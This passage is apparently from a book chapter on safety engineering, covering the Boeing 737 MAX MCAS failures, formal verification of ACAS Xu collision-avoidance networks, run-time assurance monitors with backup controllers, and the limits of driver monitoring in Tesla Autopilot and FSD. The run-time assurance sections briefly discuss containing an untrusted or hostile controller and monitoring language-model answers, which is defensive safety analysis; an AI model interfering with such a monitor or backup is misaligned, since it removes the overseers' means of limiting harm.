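That rating was "major". Boeing assumed that if MCAS acted by mistake, the crew would notice the trim wheel turning and the column growing heavy, and correct the movement at once. If the movement continued, they would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the memorised procedure, which includes cutting electrical power to the stabiliser. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume this sort of response.

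Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would and watching how pilots coped, but it left out the false sensor reading that would trigger MCAS. On a real flight, that reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not considered, in either its simulator tests or its safety assessment, how all these warnings would affect a crew's ability to recognise the problem.

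Boeing already had reason to doubt that pilots would respond quickly enough. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond, when federal guidance assumed about four. The pilot found the result "catastrophic". Boeing cited it repeatedly in internal documents but never gave it to the FAA, and no rule required it to. One slow response doesn't show how often pilots are slow, but because the whole rating depended on a fast response, it was a good reason to test many more pilots with all the alarms going.

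In a separate analysis, Boeing did find that a failed angle-of-attack sensor could be catastrophic, but it accepted the risk as extremely remote, according to The Columbian's *Inspector general report details how Boeing played down MCAS*. This analysis didn't reach the FAA either. The single-fault rule doesn't allow a single failure to be catastrophic, however unlikely it is, but the analysts may have counted the crew's failure to respond as a second fault. Even then, the two faults would not have been independent, because the bad reading that triggered MCAS also set off the alarms that distracted the crew.

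### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The FAA delegates much of its checking to *authorized representatives*, employees of the manufacturer who act on the FAA's behalf. Laws on AI audits face a related problem, since the company often pays its own auditor. In 2013, according to the House committee's staff, Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim, and an authorized representative agreed to the plan. Boeing wanted pilots who already flew the older 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and the project's chief engineer had listed MCAS as a risk to that goal.

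Boeing replied to the committee that it had told the FAA about MCAS by name many times and had called it new. The committee's staff accept that Boeing didn't hide MCAS's existence, and say it is difficult to know whether the omissions were deliberate or poor judgement. The staff worked for the Democratic majority and their language is harsh, but much of their account rests on Boeing's own emails and minutes.

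No single person at the FAA knew the whole story of MCAS. The agency's flight-test staff knew that the system had become more powerful, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The engineer who reviewed the safety assessment was also unaware of the change when he recommended delegating oversight of the system to Boeing, The Columbian reported. The FAA official who approved removing MCAS from the pilots' manual in 2016 told investigators that nobody had mentioned the changes, according to Insurance Journal (2020). That same year, an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, the two problems at the centre of both crashes, but he did not report these concerns to the FAA.

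An international panel of aviation authorities, quoted in AVweb's *Review Panel*, thought delegation was not inherently unsafe if the regulator stayed engaged, but found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. The US Department of Transportation inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the process didn't ensure that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA were independent enough. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand the safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

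### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air MAX took off from Denpasar in Indonesia with a newly fitted, second-hand angle-of-attack sensor that read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down several times. A third pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out what was happening, and the crew used the cutout switches to cut power to the stabiliser and landed safely. The captain recorded the warnings in the maintenance log but not the use of the switches. The next morning, a different crew took the same aircraft out of Jakarta. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered all but the last few activations, and the aircraft hit the sea with 189 people on board.

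Nine days later, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. Pilots who saw signs of a false reading were to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure and leave the power to the stabiliser motor off. The order didn't mention MCAS. It was an administrative measure, near the weak end of the hierarchy of controls, for a hazard that engineers could remove from the design.

On 10 March 2019, shortly after an Ethiopian Airlines MAX took off, the reading from its left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right one. The flight data suggest that the crew cut power to the motor that moves the stabiliser. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Shortly before the crash, they seem to have turned the power back on and briefly trimmed the nose up. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down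 again. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board.

*Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. The FAA later shut the repair shop that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor. Some commentators blamed the pilots, although each captain had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. But imperfect repairs and startled crews are part of airline operations, so a safety assessment that holds only without them does not apply to the conditions in which airliners fly.

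### A correct program with the wrong requirements

Bloomfield and Rushby count the MAX as a failure of requirements validation, their fifth step, because Boeing's engineers had not dealt with the likelihood and hazards of a fault in one sensor. The software worked as specified, moving the stabiliser when it received a high reading. More rigorous development under DO-178C would have meant more checks of code that was already correct, whereas a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out the single sensor.

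Boeing later changed the requirements so that MCAS acts only if both sensors agree and only once per event, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. These changes address the first three safety issues listed in the agency's own review, FAA (2022): the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority.

Experience with another aircraft had added to the false confidence. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that the system's good performance on a military tanker was sufficient evidence, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. Moving the clinic's assistant to a children's ward because of its record with adults would be the same mistake.

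In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the pilot. The FAA must review the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the checking, and must approve each employee who does delegated work. The law also forbids managers from interfering with those employees and requires manufacturers to run safety management systems. These provisions closely match the failures. But the audit's web page still lists two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations as open, including an update to the rule on adding new technology to old designs.

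Measuring pilots' responses honestly has also proved hard. After both crashes, as part of the work to return the MAX to service, the FAA ran simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Senate Commerce Committee staff, who began their inquiry with information from whistleblowers, reported that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" these tests.

### How aviation learns from accidents

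The NTSB told the Senate that it doesn't write rules or certify aircraft. It investigates accidents and makes recommendations, which the FAA can decline. This separation matters because an accident may be partly the regulator's fault, and a regulator investigating itself would have a reason to overlook its own mistakes.

Under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the inquiry, and the country that designed the aircraft takes part. Indonesia led the Lion Air inquiry, Ethiopia led the Ethiopian Airlines inquiry, and the NTSB took part in both. The purpose of an inquiry is to prevent a recurrence, not to assign blame or liability, so witnesses have more reason to be frank. Courts and prosecutors can still act separately.

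The NTSB issued seven recommendations in September 2019, before either country had finished its final report. It asked the FAA to require a reassessment of assumed pilot responses on the MAX and every other US-certified airliner, and to develop proper methods for testing such assumptions. The recommendations could be this specific because flight recorders had stored the sensor readings, stabiliser movements and pilots' inputs.

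Confidential reporting is meant to catch problems before anyone dies. In the United States, pilots, controllers and mechanics send accounts of errors and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has run it since 1976, so the reports don't go to the FAA, which could punish the sender. NASA removes names before sharing the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The Lion Air flight from Denpasar was such a near miss, and the next crew left Jakarta without knowing how the previous one had saved the aircraft.

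None of this prevented the second crash. Independent investigators can explain an accident, but they depend on others to act on their findings. They had recovered the Lion Air data recorder, and the FAA knew within days that a false reading could push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA still let the aircraft fly, and grounded it only after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Proposals to copy the system for AI

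On 17 September 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety* collected reactions. Hassan Shahidi, who heads the Flight Safety Foundation, a US non-profit, recommended no-blame investigation and rigorous testing before release. Alan Tan, who teaches aviation law at the National University of Singapore, envisaged a treaty and a UN-sponsored agency, with the United States and China taking the lead. Dennis Yap, founder of an AI company, wanted the largest developers to bear the heaviest duties, including most of the cost of testing.

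International aviation rules took decades to develop. Countries agreed some of the first in 1919, signed the Chicago Convention in 1944 and set up its governing body in 1947. Jonathan Zhang of the Singapore AI Association thinks AI can move much faster because aviation has already shown what to aim for. That is plausible for institutions, which people can copy, but less so for failure rates, since aviation's figures come from decades of accidents in machines that engineers understood. AI systems do accumulate use very quickly, with a popular chatbot having more conversations in a day than an airline has flights in a year. But this only helps if somebody records the failures, and a wrong dose taken at home is easier to miss than a plane crash.

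Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, so a lesson from one crash can protect the same design for a long time. An AI developer may replace its model before investigators finish their report, which makes findings about that model's quirks less useful. But the NTSB's most useful recommendations were about what manufacturers assume people will do when several alarms sound at once, rather than about MCAS's code. A finding of that kind would still apply after an AI model was updated.

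The commercial interest in common rules is harder to reproduce in AI. A crash frightens passengers away from other airlines too, and manufacturers need foreign regulators to accept their aircraft, so rivals gain from common rules. An AI developer may instead gain customers when a competitor has an accident. Tan points out that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, while there is little agreement on how much priority safety should have in AI. The heads of several leading AI companies have called for slower development, and President Trump has rejected the idea for fear of losing ground to China.

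These objections are strongest against a global agency and certification to numerical failure rates, and weaker against an independent investigator. One country could set up an investigator by law, with the power to obtain logs and interview staff, without first agreeing on how safe an AI system must be. The NTSB already investigates some robotaxi incidents. A new body could not investigate every bad answer from a chatbot, so it would need a threshold, perhaps a death, a serious injury or a near miss with the same cause as an earlier case. It would also need the equivalent of a flight recorder. For the clinic, that means keeping the patient's question, the answer, the model version and each filter's decision long enough for someone to connect them to a hospital admission a week later.

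## Neural networks in aircraft: collision avoidance and the rules for learned software

Programmers wrote every rule that MCAS followed, but engineers have also tried giving a flight-safety function to learned software. One of the most closely studied examples is ACAS Xu, the drone version of a new family of collision-avoidance systems called Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (the "u" stands for unmanned). It tells a drone when to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. The learned version was an early prototype with very small neural networks, so researchers could check it far more thoroughly than anyone can check a large modern model.

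### A table too big for the aircraft

ACAS Xu's designers modelled encounters between aircraft as a series of situations in which each turn changes the odds of what happens next. They used a computer to score each possible turn in each situation in advance, and stored the scores in a lookup table with seven inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. In flight, the system finds the nearest entry and picks the best of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

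The table covers 120 million situations, with five scores each (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018, *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). It took up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers had thinned it out by a factor of 180. Older avionics would need a version smaller than about 120 megabytes, and certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate the table. It needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to produce an answer, so they replaced it with 45 small networks of about 11,000 parameters each. Only one runs at a time, which made the set as fast as the table.

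In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks were about as safe as the table on average, with 1.451 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with the table's 1.472. If every encounter counted equally, those rates would mean 1,451 and 1,472 near mid-air collisions, a difference small enough to be chance.

Averages can hide where the errors are. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the networks with the table entry by entry and found that they matched it least well in situations where a collision was possible. The networks agreed with the table 92 to 99 percent of the time when the correct entry was "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 percent of the time when it was a turn. Some of these disagreements are probably harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one. The networks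 may also have learned from a different version of the table, since the tables in this comparison had nearly four times as many entries as the one Julian and colleagues describe.

### What Reluplex proved

A simulation tests only the situations it includes. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues wanted to prove statements about every input in a region, including the infinitely many between any two test points.

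Each network has 300 internal nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive (the node is on) or zero if it isn't (the node is off). If you knew which nodes were on, the network would reduce to linear equations, which a standard technique called the simplex method could solve. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, far more than any computer can try, so Reluplex avoids trying most of them.

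1. It combines the network, the region of inputs and the *opposite* of the desired property into one set of constraints. Any solution is then an input that breaks the property.
2. It searches for a solution while letting nodes temporarily violate their on-or-off rule, and repairs them one at a time.
3. If a node still needs repair after several attempts, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the node on and one with it off.
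4. Along the way, it narrows the range of values each node could take, which often shows that a node can only be on or only be off. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the rest.
5. If it finds a solution, engineers have a concrete counterexample. If no solution exists, the property holds throughout the region.

The researchers tested ten properties. Three that they proved for one network each are left out of this table.

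| Property, simplified | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, "clear of conflict" always scores better than a fixed threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | Proved for all |
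| With the intruder near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| With large vertical separation, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| With large vertical separation after "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

The researchers accepted the 35 failures because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. The failure in the last row was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and they planned to retrain the network. They also noted that their program rounds numbers as it calculates, so its proofs fall slightly short of mathematical certainty.

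The method has two limits. First, in the worst case, the work doubles with every node added, and the slowest property in the table already took about 110 hours of computing. Second, somebody has to specify the property in terms a verifier can use. "Directly ahead" can be specified as a range of angles, but the National Academies committee points out that nobody knows how to do the same for "there is a car in this image".

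### A safe network and a safe aircraft

Each of these proofs covers a single advisory, but avoiding a collision depends on a sequence of advisories and on how the aircraft moves between them. Even if a network is proved to issue a turn advisory whenever an intruder is directly ahead, the aircraft could still turn too late.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the networks and the aircraft's motion together by working backwards from near-collisions. They started with every way two aircraft could come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation, and divided these into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier and checked whether the networks would have issued the advisory that led there. They repeated this until no earlier position was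 possible or the aircraft were back outside the system's range of about 60,000 feet. The second case meant the system had failed to prevent a near-collision. They rounded the networks' inputs to a grid to keep the number of cases finite, then replayed any failures with the original networks.

They found failures within a minute, and the original networks failed too, even under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory and an intruder that flew in a straight line. In some cases, a slow drone couldn't get out of a fast intruder's way in time, which a longer detection range might fix. In a more worrying case, the drone was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back. Random simulation would rarely find such failures. When the aircraft were also closing vertically, random simulation produced about one near-collision in 21 million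 encounters.

Bak and Tran could prove safety only for the rounded version of the system, and only at restricted speeds. One proof covered a drone flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (about 680 to 820 miles per hour), faster than an airliner cruises. Another covered only a drone flying at exactly 200 feet per second and an intruder at exactly 185.

The lookup table may not be a perfect reference either. Boniol and colleagues tested the same properties on it and found that several were false. For example, the "strong right" property holds for three of the five previous advisories and fails for the other two. Katz and colleagues had proved it for only one network, so the results don't necessarily conflict, but it would have been a mistake to assume that the property held for the whole system. When a table and a property disagree, someone has to decide which is wrong, which is again requirements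 validation, the step where aviation's failures have tended to begin.

Boniol and colleagues also found a way to replace the networks. They converted the table into *binary decision diagrams*, which work like flowcharts of yes-or-no questions with duplicate branches merged. The diagrams give the same advisory as the table for every entry and take up about 12 megabytes in total, well within the limit that had made engineers turn to neural networks. Replacing the networks this way counts as substitution in the hierarchy of controls. However, the diagrams don't store the scores for each advisory, so they can't yet handle several intruders at once.

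### Run-time assurance

Engineers may not be able to verify a controller or replace it with something simpler. They can then leave it unproven and limit the harm it can do, an approach known as *run-time assurance*. It has four parts:

- an untrusted controller, which flies the aircraft most of the time and can be a neural network of any size;
- a run-time monitor, which repeatedly measures how close the aircraft is to a hazard;
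- a backup controller, which does one simple thing that engineers can certify by ordinary methods;
- a switching rule, which determines when the backup takes over and when it gives control back.

Suppose a neural network flies a drone near an airport, and the drone must never enter the exclusion zone around the runway. The backup brakes and hovers. The monitor has to switch while there is still room to stop, so it calculates

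margin = d − (v × t + v² / 2a + e),

where d is the distance to the boundary, v the drone's speed, a its braking rate and e the possible error in its position. The time t runs from one check to the next, plus the delay before the brakes work. The rule is to switch when the margin reaches zero.

In an invented example, the drone flies at its top speed of 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The monitor checks every half second, the brakes take another half second to work, and the measured position could be wrong by 5 metres. The drone therefore needs 20 metres for the delays, 50 to stop and 5 for the position error, or 75 metres in total. At 80 metres from the boundary the margin is 5 metres, and the network stays in control. Half a second later the distance is 70 metres, the margin is −5, and the backup takes over. The drone travels 10 metres before the brakes work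 and 50 more while stopping, so it stops 10 metres from the boundary according to its measured position, and at least 5 metres from it in reality. Control should return to the network only once the margin is well above zero, say 25 metres, or it would keep switching back and forth.

This calculation doesn't depend on the network. Even if the network were badly trained or hostile, the drone would still stop in time, provided the network couldn't interfere with the monitor or the backup. But the figures must hold in the worst conditions the drone will meet. If a tailwind halved its braking rate, the drone would need 100 metres to stop and would end up 40 metres inside the zone, so the operational design domain needs a wind limit.

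A monitor with a fallback works only if the monitor can measure the hazard in time and the fallback is safe. It can do this for an exclusion zone as long as its position reading is right. If the monitor and the network share a satellite receiver, one bad signal could give both the wrong position, which is a common-cause failure. The fallback also has to be safe when the monitor triggers it by mistake. MCAS acted automatically on a sensor reading too, and its response to a false reading was deadly. Hovering is much safer, but only until the battery runs low, so the fallback must also include a place to land.

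Boniol and colleagues describe fallback designs for ACAS Xu that keep parts of the original table and use them wherever the networks are known to be unreliable. This takes at least 65 megabytes for each of the five previous advisories, which uses up much of the space the networks had saved.

### Could the same method guard medical or legal advice?

A language model has an advantage over a drone because its answer can wait. The clinic's software could hold each answer for a few seconds while a monitor checks it, but it is difficult to know what the monitor should measure. *Science of Safe AI* notes that safety is less well defined for chatbots and treatment recommendations than for autonomous machines, and depends more on context.

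A simple program can catch some legal hazards, much as the clinic's dose table catches an excessive dose. It can check whether a cited court case exists and, if it knows the place and the type of notice, the deadline for answering an eviction notice. But deciding whether the case supports the argument takes legal judgement, and whether a normal dose is safe may depend on a kidney condition the patient never mentioned.

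A language model's answer also has no equivalent of the drone's distance to the boundary. The drone approaches the zone gradually, so the monitor can act with 75 metres to spare, whereas removing the word "not" can suddenly turn a safe answer into a dangerous one. A second language model could judge each answer, but it would be another untrusted component.

The usual fallback is to refuse and refer the person to a professional. That is a reasonable equivalent of an aircraft hovering when the question is about a routine prescription, but a bare refusal may do as much harm as a bad answer when someone has just taken an overdose or a tenant's deadline is tomorrow. A fixed message with the number for emergency services or a court is better, but its safety depends on the service that answers the call.

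Run-time assurance can therefore protect a narrow part of such a service. The clinic could restrict its assistant to questions whose answers a program can check against approved tables, and send all other questions to a pharmacist on duty. A monitor may still catch many bad answers outside those limits, but nobody could calculate its margin as we did for the drone.

### Certification in late 2026

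Under DO-178C, developers are expected to trace code back to written requirements. This doesn't work for a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training data. Regulators and standards bodies have been trying to address this, so far mostly with plans, guidance and drafts.

In the United States, the FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes models that stop learning before they enter service from models that keep learning in operation, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. It is a plan for developing assurance methods, so a manufacturer can't use it to show that a particular system complies.

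The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further. EASA (2026) sorts AI by its relationship to the person using it. Level 0 AI processes information with no link to decisions, Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 can decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. EASA issued guidance on Levels 1 and 2 in 2024 and a proposed update in June 2026. In November 2025 it also proposed detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act, with a three-month public consultation (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025). The specifications cover assurance, human factors and ethics for Levels 1 and 2, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025).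 A drone that followed ACAS Xu's advisories under a remote pilot's supervision would probably fall under Level 2. Without the pilot it would be at Level 3, which the first proposal doesn't cover.

EASA warns that placing a person "in the loop" is not enough, and wants the human role to be realistic in abnormal situations too. For AI tools used by aviation companies, it applies an idea close to run-time assurance. The tool itself may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

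A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, an American and a European standards body, drafted the detailed engineering standard. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents a draft that covers equipment on aircraft, crewed or uncrewed, and in air traffic management. The draft applies only to models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It leaves out information security and human factors, and the committee has put off reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until a later edition. An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and in August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists separate reports on human factors and security as drafts due in December 2026.

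The draft also bars manufacturers from using a learned component for anything above software level C, which corresponds to failures graded "major". An advisory that turns a drone into another aircraft's path would almost certainly be graded higher, so the ACAS Xu networks would probably be excluded unless an independent monitor and backup made their failures less serious. The limit is sensible, but it depends on someone grading the failure correctly, which Boeing did not do with MCAS.

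## Tesla's Autopilot: a human supervisor as the guardrail

The drone in the previous section had a program that checked its distance to a boundary every half second and braked if it came too close. In a Tesla on Autopilot, the driver does that job. Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. It is a Level 2 system on SAE International's scale of driving automation, meaning the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary.

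Another safeguard, *driver monitoring*, checks that the driver is watching. In older Teslas it mainly measured the force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. Since 2024 the main monitor has been a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). If drivers seem inattentive, the car warns them, and it can switch Autosteer off if the warnings don't help. Neither method measures attention directly, since someone can hold the wheel and face the road while thinking about something else.

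### What a supervisor needs

A person needs five things to be an effective safeguard:

- time to act, between the moment a hazard becomes visible and the last moment when acting helps;
- information about the hazard and about what the automation is going to do;
- attention, which has to last through long periods when nothing goes wrong;
- skill, which fades without practice;
- authority to overrule the machine, with controls that make this easy and no penalty for doing it.

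The same list applies to a remote assistant for robotaxis or a doctor who reviews automated prescriptions.

A car at 70 miles per hour travels about 31 metres a second and needs roughly 70 metres to stop under hard braking. If a stationary lorry comes into view five seconds ahead, it is about 156 metres away, so the driver has less than three seconds to notice it, realise that the car isn't going to brake, and press the pedal. A driver who is watching the road has enough time to do this, but one who has just looked down to read a message does not.

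Attention is harder to secure because better automation tends to reduce it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its driver misses 1 in 100 of them, so it crashes about once every 100,000 miles. Engineers then reduce the mistakes to one every 10,000 miles, and the driver goes months without having to intervene. If the driver relaxes enough to miss 1 in 10, the car still crashes about once every 100,000 miles. Researchers call this loss of vigilance *automation complacency*. A related problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

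### What NHTSA found in the crashes

In August 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Teslas on Autopilot that had hit stopped emergency vehicles. NHTSA began with 11 crashes and eventually reviewed 956. The categories below come from its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
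|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off Autosteer by accident, while cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |
| Tesla was using an early version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not fully on or unrelated, or too little evidence | 377 | 15 |
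| Other | 37 | 0 |

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators were able to determine how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in eight. Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes with braking data, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Most of these drivers had enough time to react but were not paying attention. The monitoring didn't catch this, and NHTSA found that drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's monitoring requirements.

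These figures show that drivers could satisfy the monitoring without supervising the car, but they can't measure how often drivers fail to supervise, because a driver who brakes in time leaves no crash to review.

Part of the problem with accidental switch-offs was that drivers might not notice them. Turning the wheel slightly too hard could disable Autosteer while cruise control kept the car moving. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after the switch-off.

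Autopilot also discouraged drivers from intervening. When they tried to steer, it resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak driver monitoring with a system that had few limits on its use, and thought the name "Autopilot" invited too much trust. It described the result as a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do.

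### The recall and the inquiry into it

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all of those it had on US roads. It disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily, as Digital Trends reports. The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) describes:

- larger warnings, higher on the screen, in two models;
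- closer monitoring just after the driver turns Autopilot on;
- stricter attention requirements near traffic lights and stop signs off the highway;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings;
- an optional setting under which an accidental turn of the wheel switches off cruise control as well as Autosteer, so that the car slows noticeably.

Most of these changes are administrative controls, near the weak end of the hierarchy. Tesla could have enforced an operational design domain with an engineering control that prevented drivers from turning on Autopilot where there is cross traffic. The update tightened the attention checks on such roads but still let drivers use Autopilot there.

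By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update in 98.8 percent of the recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure doesn't show whether the update worked. NHTSA had opened an inquiry into that question in April 2024 (*Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*, 2024). By then it had found 20 crashes of the same three main types in updated cars. When its testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The optional setting was also off by default in updated cars, and drivers could change it while driving.

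Twenty crashes in a little over four months is about five a month, compared with about 18 crashes of the same types a month in the year to August 2023. But the count was preliminary, cars received the update at different times, and NHTSA was still asking Tesla how many miles the updated cars had driven on Autopilot. So the apparent fall is only weak evidence that the remedy helped.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

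On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Model S on Autopilot kills bystander* (2026).

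A federal judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Tesla blames the driver's recklessness and denies that a defect caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs reply that Autopilot was defective and that McGee had been misled about its safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026).

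A manufacturers' association told the court that the verdict against Tesla punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers argued that liability gives companies a reason to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026).

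McGee could have been reckless and Autopilot defective at the same time. People reach for their phones in ordinary cars too, so a hazard analysis of a system that relieves them of steering has to account for it. Boeing made a similar mistake when it assumed that pilots would respond promptly. Still, a jury's percentages divide responsibility for one crash, and an engineer can't use them to estimate how much a better monitor would have reduced the risk.

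### Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in late 2026

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also responds to traffic signals and changes lanes, but the driver must still watch the road constantly. In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating 58 incidents in which cars using FSD had reportedly broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights or driving on the wrong side of the road. Fourteen of these were crashes, and 23 people were hurt.

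NHTSA is also investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. The system relies entirely on cameras, which glare, fog and dust can obscure, so Tesla added software that is supposed to detect the problem and warn the driver. In the crashes covered by NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the software failed to detect common conditions of this kind or gave no warning until immediately before impact. The investigation, which NHTSA upgraded in March 2026, concerns nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla's own analysis suggested that a later update might have affected three of the nine. Even an attentive driver needs to know when the automation has stopped working, but the drivers in these crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to intervene, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026).

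Inattention also remains a problem. In September 2026 a congressman wrote to the US transportation secretary about 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep in moving Teslas (CNA, *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*). The camera-based monitoring doesn't activate in poor light or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, according to the owner's manual quoted by Digital Trends. In October a Tesla drove through a closed section of freeway in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two police officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD on, but investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on.

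Version 15, which Tesla began releasing in November 2026, monitors drivers more reliably when they wear hats or sunglasses. According to the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), it also monitors them less strictly in the settings for faster driving, where they have less time to recover from a lapse.

Outsiders often have difficulty telling what part the software played in a crash. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) relies on partly redacted federal records. Federal investigators confirmed that the driver in another fatal crash had overridden FSD (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

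### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla's main defence is that people crash less with its software than without it. Its October 2026 report gives 6.0 million miles per major collision with FSD on, compared with 0.66 million for the average US driver. Tesla counts a crash against FSD if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it, so a last-second handover doesn't remove the crash from the total. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that nobody has independently audited the figures.

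The average US driver is a poor comparison for FSD because many Americans drive older cars without automatic emergency braking. By Tesla's own figures, Teslas driven manually with active safety features on went 2.0 million miles between major collisions, so FSD's advantage over them is only about three to one.

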